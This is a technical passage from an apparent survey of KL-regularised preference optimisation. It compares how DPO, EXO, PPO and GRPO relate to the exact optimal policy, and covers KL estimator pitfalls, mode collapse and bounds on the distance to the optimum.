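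The settings also favoured EXO. Ji and colleagues tuned β_π and β_r for EXO and ran DPO with the same values. On preference pairs, β_π was 0.5, so DPO was solving a problem with β = 0.5, ten times the β of the versions that used a reward model. EXO's stronger tilt at the same β_π probably accounts for some of its advantage there. They gave PPO ten tuning trials across both datasets and kept its default β of 0.1, while EXO with a reward model had β = 0.05. They didn't report KL divergences for the two tasks, so the win rates don't show how well each method optimised the KL-regularised objective.

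One of their additional experiments is more informative about exactness. They kept β at 0.05 on the dialogue task and varied how they split it. With β_π = 1, the only split for which the theorem concerns J itself, EXO beat the chosen replies 52 per cent of the time, the same as PPO. Against the reference model, EXO won 76.5 per cent of the time and PPO 66.5 per cent. The 60 per cent in the table came from β_π = 0.5. EXO worked well in these tests, but perhaps not because it follows the exact gradient.

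### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

Ji and colleagues prefer reverse KL because it is "mode-seeking". Suppose, for example, that π* answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, but the model has to pick its two words independently. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever produces "New Angeles", so the model minimises it by always naming the same city, which gives a divergence of log 2. Forward KL is infinite if the model never produces one of the two cities, and it is lowest when the model picks each word with probability 1/2, which makes half of its answers nonsense.

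Ji and colleagues essentially argue that one good answer is better for a user than a mixture of good answers and nonsense. They also estimated the learned distributions on 256 samples for each of several film-review prompts. EXO followed π* closely on responses that are likely under the reference model, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. Other researchers use the same intuition to criticise reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning models to it and tries to approximate forward KL within groups of responses.

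A language model can choose its second word after seeing the first, so it doesn't have the limitation in the two-city example. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual intuition depends on such limitations. In their simulations, fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks gave the textbook contrast between the two directions. A distribution with a separate probability for each outcome recovered both peaks with either direction.

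They attribute the loss of diversity to π* itself, where the odds between two responses equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as under the reference model for any β, so a correct but unusual proof remains as rare relative to the usual proof as it was before training. In the four-response example, C and D are equally likely at β = 1/log 3 ≈ 0.91, and π* prefers C above that value and D below it.

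A developer who changes the penalty from KL(π ‖ π_ref) to KL(π_ref ‖ π) in the hope of broader coverage changes the target, and training still isn't forward-KL fitting. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the solution becomes β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four responses at β = 1, this gives (0.162, 0.144, 0.138, 0.557), so D gets more than half the probability and C gets less than A.

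The remedy is to adjust the reward of every response above a quality threshold to cancel its disadvantage under the reference model, so that π* gives all of them equal probability. With a threshold of 2 in the four-response example, D's reward rises from 3 to 3.10, C's stays the same, and each ends up with a probability of 0.31.

In one test, Qwen2.5-3B received equal rewards for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single answer, across several values of β, while many runs with adjusted rewards kept both answers about equally likely. This shows that adjusting the rewards works, but it isn't clean evidence for the proposed cause of the collapse. With equal rewards, π* keeps the reference model's odds between "1" and "2". Most of the collapsed runs settled on "1", the likelier answer under the reference model, but some settled on "2". Those runs did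 not converge to π*, so something in the training process must also have contributed.

The revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, for ICLR 2026, is more careful, acknowledging that the choice of penalty affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward term and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' account, since reducing β weakens the counterweight.

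Which side of the dispute is right therefore depends on how limited real language models are. No efficient autoregressive model can represent every π*, but nobody has shown that the shortfall on ordinary prompts is like the one in the two-city example. If the shortfall is small, the direction of the KL matters much less than β and the rewards.

### Fitting by forward KL

The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), has a simple gradient. Reducing it means making samples from π* more likely under π, which is supervised fine-tuning on ideal data. GX-Chen and colleagues note that methods that fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring responses can be seen as rough versions of this.

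*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) introduced a way to do it without samples from the target, called distributional policy gradients. Draw responses from some other distribution q that covers the target, and weight each one:

−∇KL(π* ‖ π) = (1/Z) × E_q[(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/q(y | x)) ∇log π(y | x)].

For a single prompt, Z only scales the gradient, so it can be absorbed into the learning rate. With many prompts, leaving Z out gives more influence to prompts where it is large, so training requires an estimate of Z for each prompt. The choice of q matters more, because if q is the reference model and β = 0.1, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gets 22,000 times the weight, and a few high-reward samples dominate the update. The 2019 paper avoided sampling from the changing policy because doing so could make training unstable. *A Distributional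 Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) starts with the original model as q and replaces it with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target than q is, which speeds up convergence.

These methods can fit targets that an ordinary reward can't express. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the example of a distribution that balances the genders and topics in a model's output. A fixed reward scores one response at a time, so it can't measure whether a collection of responses is balanced. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) identifies advantage-weighted regression as a closely related method that also fits a reward-weighted distribution by forward KL but uses stored data.

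### Making the adjusted reward flat

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use the formula for π* in another way. Define the adjusted reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

When π = π*, R equals β log Z(x) for every response. In the four-response example at β = 1, the responses have R values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 before training and 1.23 for all four at the exact solution. A trainer can therefore reduce the differences in R between responses to the same prompt without knowing Z.

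Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, measure the differences with

L = β log E[exp(R/β)] − E[R],

where the averages run over whatever responses are available. By Jensen's inequality, L is never negative, and it is zero only if R is constant. When the responses come from the current policy, L is exactly the regret. For the untrained model in the example, it is log 3.43 − 0.75 = 0.48, which is the regret of leaving the model unchanged.

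The trainer treats the sampled responses as fixed data. Zhang and Zhang show that the gradient then points along the forward KL, even though the value of the loss is a reverse KL.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses least squares instead. Its method, KLPO, uses the version of the model that generated the data as the reference. For whole responses, choosing the best constant for each prompt turns the squared error into the variance of R divided by 2β, which is 0.39 for the untrained model in the example. This quantity approximates the regret well once R is nearly flat. If the network can't represent π*, least squares may produce a different policy from the one that maximises J, because it minimises the average of log²(π/π*) over the sampled responses.

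Both methods are attractive mainly because they can learn from stale responses. Large training runs generate responses on separate machines that often hold an earlier version of the model. The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio of its new to its old probability. If the two versions differ by 1 per cent in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, that ratio is 21,000. Taking the logarithm reduces it to about 10, which a regression can handle easily. However, the ratio still appears in Zhang and Zhang's bound on the regret, which is L times the largest ratio of the current policy to the policy that generated the data. This can be enormous for long responses.

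KLPO also has a token-level version that needs only one response per prompt. It applies a separate KL-regularised problem to each next token, and the constant at each step is a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which takes little compute. However, this changes the target. Zhang notes that the token-level solutions generally don't multiply to the exact solution for whole responses.

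### A reference model that moves

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches shares within a group, as EXO does, but draws the responses from the current policy. Suppose one of four responses is correct and gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and each starts with a share of 0.25. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation of 0.43 before exponentiation gives the correct response a target share of 0.77. With forward KL, each response's log probability gets a push equal to its target share minus its current share, so the correct response starts with +0.52 and the others with −0.17. The pushes add up to zero and shrink as the shares approach the target.

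Qu and colleagues tested forward and reverse KL on logic, maths, programming and geometry problems, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Both improved on ordinary group-based reinforcement learning with matching targets, and forward KL was especially competitive. This is some evidence against preferring reverse KL in general, although pass/fail problems differ from the summaries that Ji and colleagues studied.

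They start each round from the latest policy, and no penalty ties the model to where it began, so their target isn't π* for the original reference model. Zhang and Zhang's method also resets its reference periodically. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 46.6 per cent with resets and 33.0 per cent with a fixed reference.

If each round is solved exactly, T rounds at β with resets between them give the exact solution for β/T relative to the original model. In the four-response example, two rounds at β = 1 give the policy for β = 0.5, and further rounds bring the policy closer to always answering D. The accuracy gain from resets therefore comes partly from a much weaker KL penalty. This may be harmless on maths problems with reliable checkers, but with a learned reward it removes most of the protection that the penalty was supposed to provide, unless the developer limits the number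 of rounds.

### How different this is from reinforcement learning

Another option is to learn log Z along with the policy. Relative trajectory balance, a method from the literature on generative flow networks, adds a trainable estimate of Z and minimises the squared difference between R/β and the logarithm of that estimate. Its inventors reported that it recovered a weighted mixture of 25 two-dimensional Gaussians, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed some of them.

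Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, show that the relative trajectory balance loss equals the loss of Trust-PCL, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018, up to a factor of β². They trace the reported failure to the rewards in the comparison, which didn't add up to the intended total and so defined a different π*. With the rewards corrected, a simple reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty recovered all the curves about as accurately.

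When the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of relative trajectory balance equals that of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, apart from a term that affects only the noise. Zhang proves a similar result for KLPO when the policy and the sampler are the same. The gradients differ when the data come from another source, as in EXO and DPO, or when the loss is based on forward KL. The source of a method's responses and its reference model are therefore more informative than whether it counts as reinforcement learning.

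## What do PPO and GRPO compute instead, and how far do they land from the exact solution?

PPO and GRPO, a simpler relative that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, both start from the gradient of the alignment objective. That gradient is an average over the policy's own responses:

∇J(π) = E_π[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)], with R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

R is the adjusted reward, which is the same for every response at the exact solution. A trainer could sample responses, compute R for each, and change their log probabilities in proportion to R. Subtracting a baseline (any number that doesn't depend on the response) leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make the gradient estimate less noisy. With enough samples and small enough steps, this procedure follows the true gradient.

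Even then, the result depends on when training stops. In the four-response example at β = 1, with one adjustable score per response, the gradient weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so the first full step raises C's score by 0.19 and D's by only 0.11. C then has 1.33 times its reference probability and D has 1.24 times. The exact solution for any β raises D's probability by a larger factor than C's, so stopping early does not give the exact solution for a larger β. Ziegler and colleagues' PPO policy fell well short of the optimum until they trained it for longer.

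### A PPO step

One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows:

1. Draw responses from the current policy, π_old, and score them with the reward model.
2. At each token, subtract β times the log ratio of π_old to π_ref from the reward.
3. Use a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token. The advantage A measures how much better things turned out than the critic predicted.
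4. Make several passes over the same responses, adjusting the policy to raise the average of min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A}. Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function limits ρ to the range shown.

Sampling in step 1 adds noise but no bias, and a critic used only as a baseline adds no bias either. PPO usually also uses the critic's predictions in place of part of the later reward, so errors in the critic bias the gradient.

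Step 4 reuses responses from a policy that has since changed. The ratio ρ corrects for the change in each token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. The ratio for the whole response would correct for both, but it is too noisy for long responses.

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20 per cent. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 then takes about 34 batches, even if the token appears in every one. Clipping slows training but needn't change where it ends, because near a fixed point the steps can be small enough that ρ never reaches the clipping limits.

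### A GRPO step

GRPO has no critic. For each prompt, it draws a group of G responses and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped update, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward. The original version also divides each response's contribution by its length, so it penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

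Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. For pass/fail rewards, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward part of the average gradient is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct response. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Prompts at those two extremes therefore get about five times the weight of prompts at p = 0.5, while the KL penalty keeps the same weight on all of them. The formula assumes large groups. With groups of eight and p = 0.01, 92 per cent of groups contain no correct response, so all their advantages are zero.

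### Three estimates of the KL divergence

Computing KL(π ‖ π_ref) exactly would take a sum over all responses, so trainers estimate it from samples. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, popularised three estimators in a blog post. For a response drawn from π, let u = π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x). Then

k1 = −log u,  k2 = (log u)²/2,  k3 = u − 1 − log u.

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. A single k1 value can be negative, though the divergence never is. The average of u under π is the sum of π × π_ref/π over all responses, which is 1, so adding u − 1 to k1 doesn't change its average. The result is k3, which is never negative because log u is at most u − 1. When u is near 1, a Taylor expansion of k3 gives k2, which is biased but nearly right for two similar policies.

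In the four-response example with β = 1, the true divergence at the exact solution is 0.53 nats. Both k1 and k3 average 0.53, while k2 averages 0.67. The standard deviation of a single value is 1.03 for k1 and 0.45 for k3, which explains why k3 is popular.

### A correct estimate with a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. For any estimator k,

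∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

The first term captures how k changes for a given response, and the second captures how often the policy produces each response. If a programmer adds k to the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the result contains only the first term. If the programmer subtracts k from the reward, it contains only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what this means for all three estimators in the loss, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, do the same for k1 and k3 in both places. Treating the response as a single unit, the average gradient of the penalty is:

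| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Zero | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |
| k2 | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Biased |
| k3 | ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

Putting k1 in the loss imposes no penalty at all, because the average of ∇log π under π is always zero. The biased estimator k2 gives exactly the right gradient there, since differentiating (log u)²/2 gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which penalises the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the objective. (Authors disagree about which of the two directions to call "reverse", so the formulas are a safer guide than the names.)

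Putting k3 in the reward is worse. At the exact solution in the example, A has 0.29 times its reference probability, so a KL penalty should pull it up. The k1 value for A is −1.23, which acts as a bonus. Its k3 value is 1.20, above the average of 0.53, so A is penalised more than average and becomes rarer still. Because k3 is never negative, its sign doesn't show whether a response has become too common or too rare.

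Trainers compute these estimates one token at a time, which adds a further complication for language models. Suppose the policy and the reference model choose the first token identically, but after one of the possible first tokens the policy diverges from the reference by 5 nats. Following the true gradient makes that token less likely. A penalty in the loss uses only the first token's own log ratio, which is zero, so it has no effect on that choice. The correct weight on each token includes the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. Tang and Munos point out that k3 in the loss, computed token by token, doesn't follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

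### How much the errors matter

Tang and Munos measured the distance to π* on a small problem with 100 possible responses and random rewards. With the correct gradient, the policy approached π* and then levelled off, ending closer when they used more samples per step. Differentiating k1 or k3 left the policy no closer to π* than when it started. The k3 version converged to the solution that GX-Chen and colleagues describe for a KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty.

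When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems with β = 0.001, the correct estimator and differentiated k3 gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of the KL nearly agree. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion, so the policy started far from its reference. Differentiated k3 barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and gradients that accounted for later tokens did so faster.

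Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with β between 0.05 and 1. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, which is consistent with that term contributing only noise. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was 6 per cent on maths and 19 per cent on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on maths and 4 per cent on science.

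Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. Their case would be stronger if they had measured the objective, because accuracy also rose whenever they lowered β. Putting k1 in the reward may therefore have given higher accuracy partly by restraining the policy less. They found that the policy stayed closer to the reference model with k3 in the loss, as measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π), but they don't think this explains the gap in accuracy.

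### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, ask which policy GRPO leaves unchanged once it gets there. They ignore clipping and treat each response as a unit. For large groups, the fixed point satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / [1 − (r(y) − r̄)/(βσ)],

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. This is the solution for a KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty with βσ in place of β. Solving the equation numerically for the four responses at β = 1 gives:

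| Policy | A | B | C | D | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.48 |
| Exact solution | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss, rewards not normalised | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.557 | 0.18 |
| GRPO, large groups | 0.190 | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.484 | 0.12 |

GRPO gives more probability than the exact solution π* to both the best response and the worst, and less to the two in between. The exact solution suppresses bad responses exponentially as their reward falls, while GRPO's formula suppresses them only in inverse proportion to how far they score below the mean. If βσ = 0.1 and a response scores 1 below the mean, GRPO leaves it with 1/11 of its reference probability. In the exact solution with β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 22,000.

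Normalisation weakens the optimisation in this example because σ is 1.19, which is greater than 1. Pass/fail rewards have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so normalisation strengthens the optimisation for them, and does so more as the policy becomes more certain and σ shrinks. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, Vojnovic and Yun prove that the right answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), provided the reference model gives it a nonzero probability. At β = 0.04, the default they cite for a popular training library, this lower bound is 99.8 per cent.

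The exact solution has no such floor. If the right answer has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward 1 higher than the wrong answer's, π* with β = 0.04 gives it a probability of only about 7 per cent. Real training would never sample that answer, so the difference here is theoretical. GRPO's result also doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap. The right answer ends up with the same probability whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 10, whereas its odds under π* are very different in the two cases.

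Two changes make GRPO optimise the standard objective. The first multiplies each response's k3 penalty by π/π_old before differentiating, which restores the missing part of the gradient. The second subtracts the group mean from the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. Because the mean includes each response's own reward, this multiplies all reward gaps by 1 − 1/G. With groups of eight, the result is the exact solution for a β about 14 per cent larger. Correcting only the penalty isn't enough, because Vojnovic and Yun find that the normalised rewards can then leave two different optimal policies for the same question.

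The more recent *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) targets π* from the start. It proves that a policy is the exact solution if and only if β log(π/π_ref) equals the policy's advantage everywhere, with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward. For whole responses, this means R is the same for every response to a prompt, and the method fits this condition by least squares, as KLPO does. When the responses are sampled from the current policy, the gradient is again that of J.

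They weight each response from an older policy by the ratio of the whole response's new probability to its old one. They note that these weights tend to be small for long responses, and welcome this as a push towards concise reasoning. But the weights must average 1, so a few rare, enormous weights offset the many small ones, and a finite sample usually misses them. The push towards brevity is therefore a sampling error, since the objective doesn't reward short answers.

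### Clipping the penalty itself

Some trainers also limit the log ratio in the KL penalty to between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme responses can't destabilise training. This is separate from PPO's clip, which applies to the ratio between the policy and its own recent version.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how far the objective measured on a finite sample can be from the true one. Their bound includes a sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts and responses, an error from the learned reward, and a clipping error. The clipping error is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio, and more data does not reduce it. A smaller clipping threshold τ makes the estimate less noisy but moves it further from the true objective.

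The value of τ that minimises the bound clips a fraction of responses that depends only on the sample size and the desired confidence. With four responses per prompt and 95 per cent confidence, this fraction is 14 per cent for 1,000 prompts and 4 per cent for 10,000. The bound relies on worst-case estimates of the noise, so this choice of τ probably clips too much.

It also applies to a policy that is already fixed. Clipping is riskier during training, because moving further from the reference model adds no penalty beyond τ. In the four-response example at β = 1, always answering D has a true objective of 0.004, and π* has 1.23. If τ = 1, the penalty for always answering D falls from 3 nats to 1, which raises its objective to 2, while that of π* rises only to 1.42. Maximising the clipped objective would therefore lead away from π*, to a policy worse than the untrained model.

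### Training without a KL penalty

Other trainers set β to zero. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open training system from 2025, whose developers argue that removing the penalty lets the model explore more and saves memory. They also note that Prime-RL, an open training library, seems to have removed its KL loss term. Leaving out the penalty is evidently accepted in training for reasoning, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how common it is.

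Yao and colleagues compared the options on three Qwen3 base models, trained with about 12,000 maths problems. The figures below are the percentages of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO without KL | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, k3 in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
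| GRPO, KL in the reward | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Future-KL correction | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

On all six benchmarks, dropping the penalty helped the largest model and hurt the middle one, so these results don't support a general rule. The last row is Yao and colleagues' own method, which normalises the rewards as GRPO does, then subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards. This method was clearly best for the largest model, but it doesn't target π* because it still normalises the rewards.

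Normalisation probably explains why putting the KL penalty in the reward led to collapse in Yao and colleagues' runs but gave Shah and colleagues their best results. Shah and colleagues subtracted a baseline in those runs and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues deducted the KL penalty and then divided. If all the responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the KL deduction. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β and rescales these differences to unit standard deviation, so even a tiny penalty has as much influence as the correctness of an answer.

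Without a KL penalty, any policy that produces only top-scoring responses is an exact solution, and with pass/fail rewards there are usually many such policies. Suppose C and D are both correct and A and B are wrong. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which gives C a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25. At β = 0, always answering C, always answering D and every mixture of the two score the same. Which of these the policy reaches depends on training. The policy starts out sampling C three times as often as D, so gradient ascent reinforces C more and widens the gap.

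### Measuring the distance to the exact solution

When there is a penalty, the identity for regret gives the distance to π* as

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − J(π)/β.

Sampling from the policy is enough to estimate J(π), so the hard part is estimating log Z. One quick check doesn't need log Z. If R varies among the policy's own responses, the policy is not π*. But a constant R doesn't show that the policy is π*, since R is also constant for a policy that always answers D.

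Averaging exp(r/β) over K responses from the reference model gives an unbiased estimate of Z, but by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. This makes the policy look closer to π* than it is. Replacing one of the K responses with an exact sample from π* makes the estimate of log Z too high on average, so the averages of the two estimates bracket log Z. In the four-response example at β = 1, log Z is 1.23. The bounds are 0.75 and 1.76 for K = 1, and 0.92 and 1.55 for K = 2.

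For rare targets, plain sampling needs an impractically large K. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tighten the bounds by steering the responses as they grow. Their method uses a "twist" function ψ, a learned estimate of the value function. It keeps K partial responses and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial response by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution q. This can be the reference model or a version of it guided by ψ.
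2. Give each one the weight [π_ref(token)/q(token)] × ψ(text with the token)/ψ(text without it). At the last token, exp(r/β) takes the place of ψ in the numerator.
3. Record the average weight, then draw K partial responses with replacement in proportion to their weights. Promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

Multiplying the recorded averages gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average however bad ψ is, and the logarithm of this estimate gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include an exact sample from π* among the K responses and keep it through every round. The gap between the bounds also limits how far the sampler's output can be from π*, measured by KL in both directions.

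The first test used toxic stories from a very small model, with a threshold so strict that plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Averaging over ordinary samples generally failed because none met the threshold. Resampling with learned twists produced tight bounds once K was large enough, and drawing tokens from the guided proposal did so with a K orders of magnitude smaller.

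### How far PPO landed

Zhao and colleagues used upper and lower bounds on log Z to measure the KL divergence between trained policies and the exact solution in both directions. They tested three tasks. In the first, TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters, generated stories that a classifier would label toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" as a one-star review. The reward in these two tasks was the log probability of the classifier's label, with β = 1, so the reverse KL equals the regret. The third task was infilling, where TinyStories wrote 15 tokens to lead into a given 10-token ending.

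They compared PPO with distributional policy gradients, which fit π* by forward KL, and with token-by-token sampling guided by twists from their own training method. The divergences from π* in nats were:

| Method | Toxicity: reverse | Toxicity: forward | Reviews: reverse | Reviews: forward | Infilling: reverse | Infilling: forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |
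| Distributional policy gradients | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| Guided sampling | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL of the three and the highest forward KL, as expected from its objective. Its reverse KL of about 1 nat is still substantial. At that distance, a typical response from the policy is about e (2.7) times as likely under the policy as under π*.

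On infilling, PPO did worse than distributional policy gradients even in reverse KL, which PPO is supposed to minimise. The choice of KL direction can't explain that, so PPO must have failed to optimise its own objective well. The task was unusually hard for PPO because a single network had to handle thousands of different endings, each with its own π*, and PPO learned only from its own attempts. The other two methods trained on exact samples, which are easy to get for this task. When the model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample for the ending formed by the last 10.

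These 2024 results come from models that were tiny even then, so they are little evidence of how far a current model lands from π*. Shah and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used models up to hundreds of times larger, but they mainly reported benchmark accuracies, which don't measure the distance to π*. Applying the two-sided bounds to such models would also require exact samples from π*, which are rarely available for a learned reward with a small β. With only the lower bound on log Z, a developer could show that a policy is far from the exact solution but not that it is close.

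## When do direct preference methods and reinforcement learning reach the same policy?

PPO and GRPO can fail to reach π* because their updates only approximate the gradient of the objective. DPO's loss is an ordinary classification loss on preference pairs, which is much easier to minimise, so the main question about DPO is whether the policy that minimises it is π*. This section compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model to the same pairs and then maximises the KL-regularised objective for that reward. The comparison first assumes that both methods optimise perfectly.

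### The conditions for a shared optimum

Both methods reach π* when four conditions hold:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward r.
2. The reward model can represent r, and the policy network can represent π*.
3. There are enough comparisons to make sampling noise negligible.
4. The compared pairs link all the responses that matter. Comparing A with B and C with D, for example, reveals nothing about the gap between B and C.

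Reward-model training and DPO minimise the same loss, which under these conditions is lowest when the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt is correct. Reinforcement learning turns the correct reward into π*. DPO reaches the same policy because π* is the only one whose implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has the correct differences. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use this case as a baseline and then study what happens when the models are too limited.

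Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a different equivalence, which holds even with little data. Suppose the reward model can express exactly the implicit rewards of the policy network and nothing else. Any policy is the exact solution for its own implicit reward. If the reward model settles on the implicit reward of the DPO policy, perfect reinforcement learning therefore leads straight back to the DPO policy. The two methods then agree, though they may agree on a bad policy. (With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best DPO solution over all policies.)

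### A response that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example of how DPO can fail when the preference pairs leave out a response. The reference model gives three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. DPO's loss is log(1 + (π(y₂)/π(y₁))^β), which is zero whenever π(y₂) = 0. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore fits the data perfectly while giving 90 per cent of its probability to y₃, which the reference model never produces. Reinforcement learning can't reach this policy, because π* is zero wherever π_ref is zero.

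Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that such examples need people who always prefer y₁, which implies an infinite reward gap. But the problem also occurs with noisy preferences. Suppose people prefer y₁ 73 per cent of the time, a reward gap of 1, and β = 1. Even with unlimited comparisons of y₁ and y₂, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities and is lowest when that ratio is e. The exact solution gives the three responses probabilities of (0.731, 0.269, 0), which have this ratio, but so do (0.073, 0.027, 0.9).

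Song and colleagues prove that DPO can still fail even when the overall level of its implicit reward is also nearly right on the responses in the data, although that level can't be determined from comparisons. If the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both y₁ and y₂, their probabilities shrink by a factor of exp(−0.1/β), and the lost probability goes to y₃. This is 10 per cent of the total at β = 1 and 63 per cent at β = 0.1. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

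Real reference models give almost every response some probability, which weakens the contrast between the methods. Suppose the reference probability of y₃ is 0.001, with the rest split equally among the other responses. At β = 1, the policy with 0.9 on y₃ is now the exact solution for a reward model that scores y₃ about 8.7 higher than y₁. A reward model is unlikely to be that wrong. At β = 0.1, the required gap is only 0.87, which is a much more plausible error.

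The guarantees that Song and colleagues derive have the same weakness. DPO's regret is at most proportional to the largest ratio between the probability any allowed policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. The RLHF bound takes this maximum only over policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, where R is the largest absolute value the reward model can output. This bound is never worse than DPO's and can be much better. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, however, the KL limit is 40 nats, which still allows a policy that always gives one response whose reference probability is e⁻⁴⁰.

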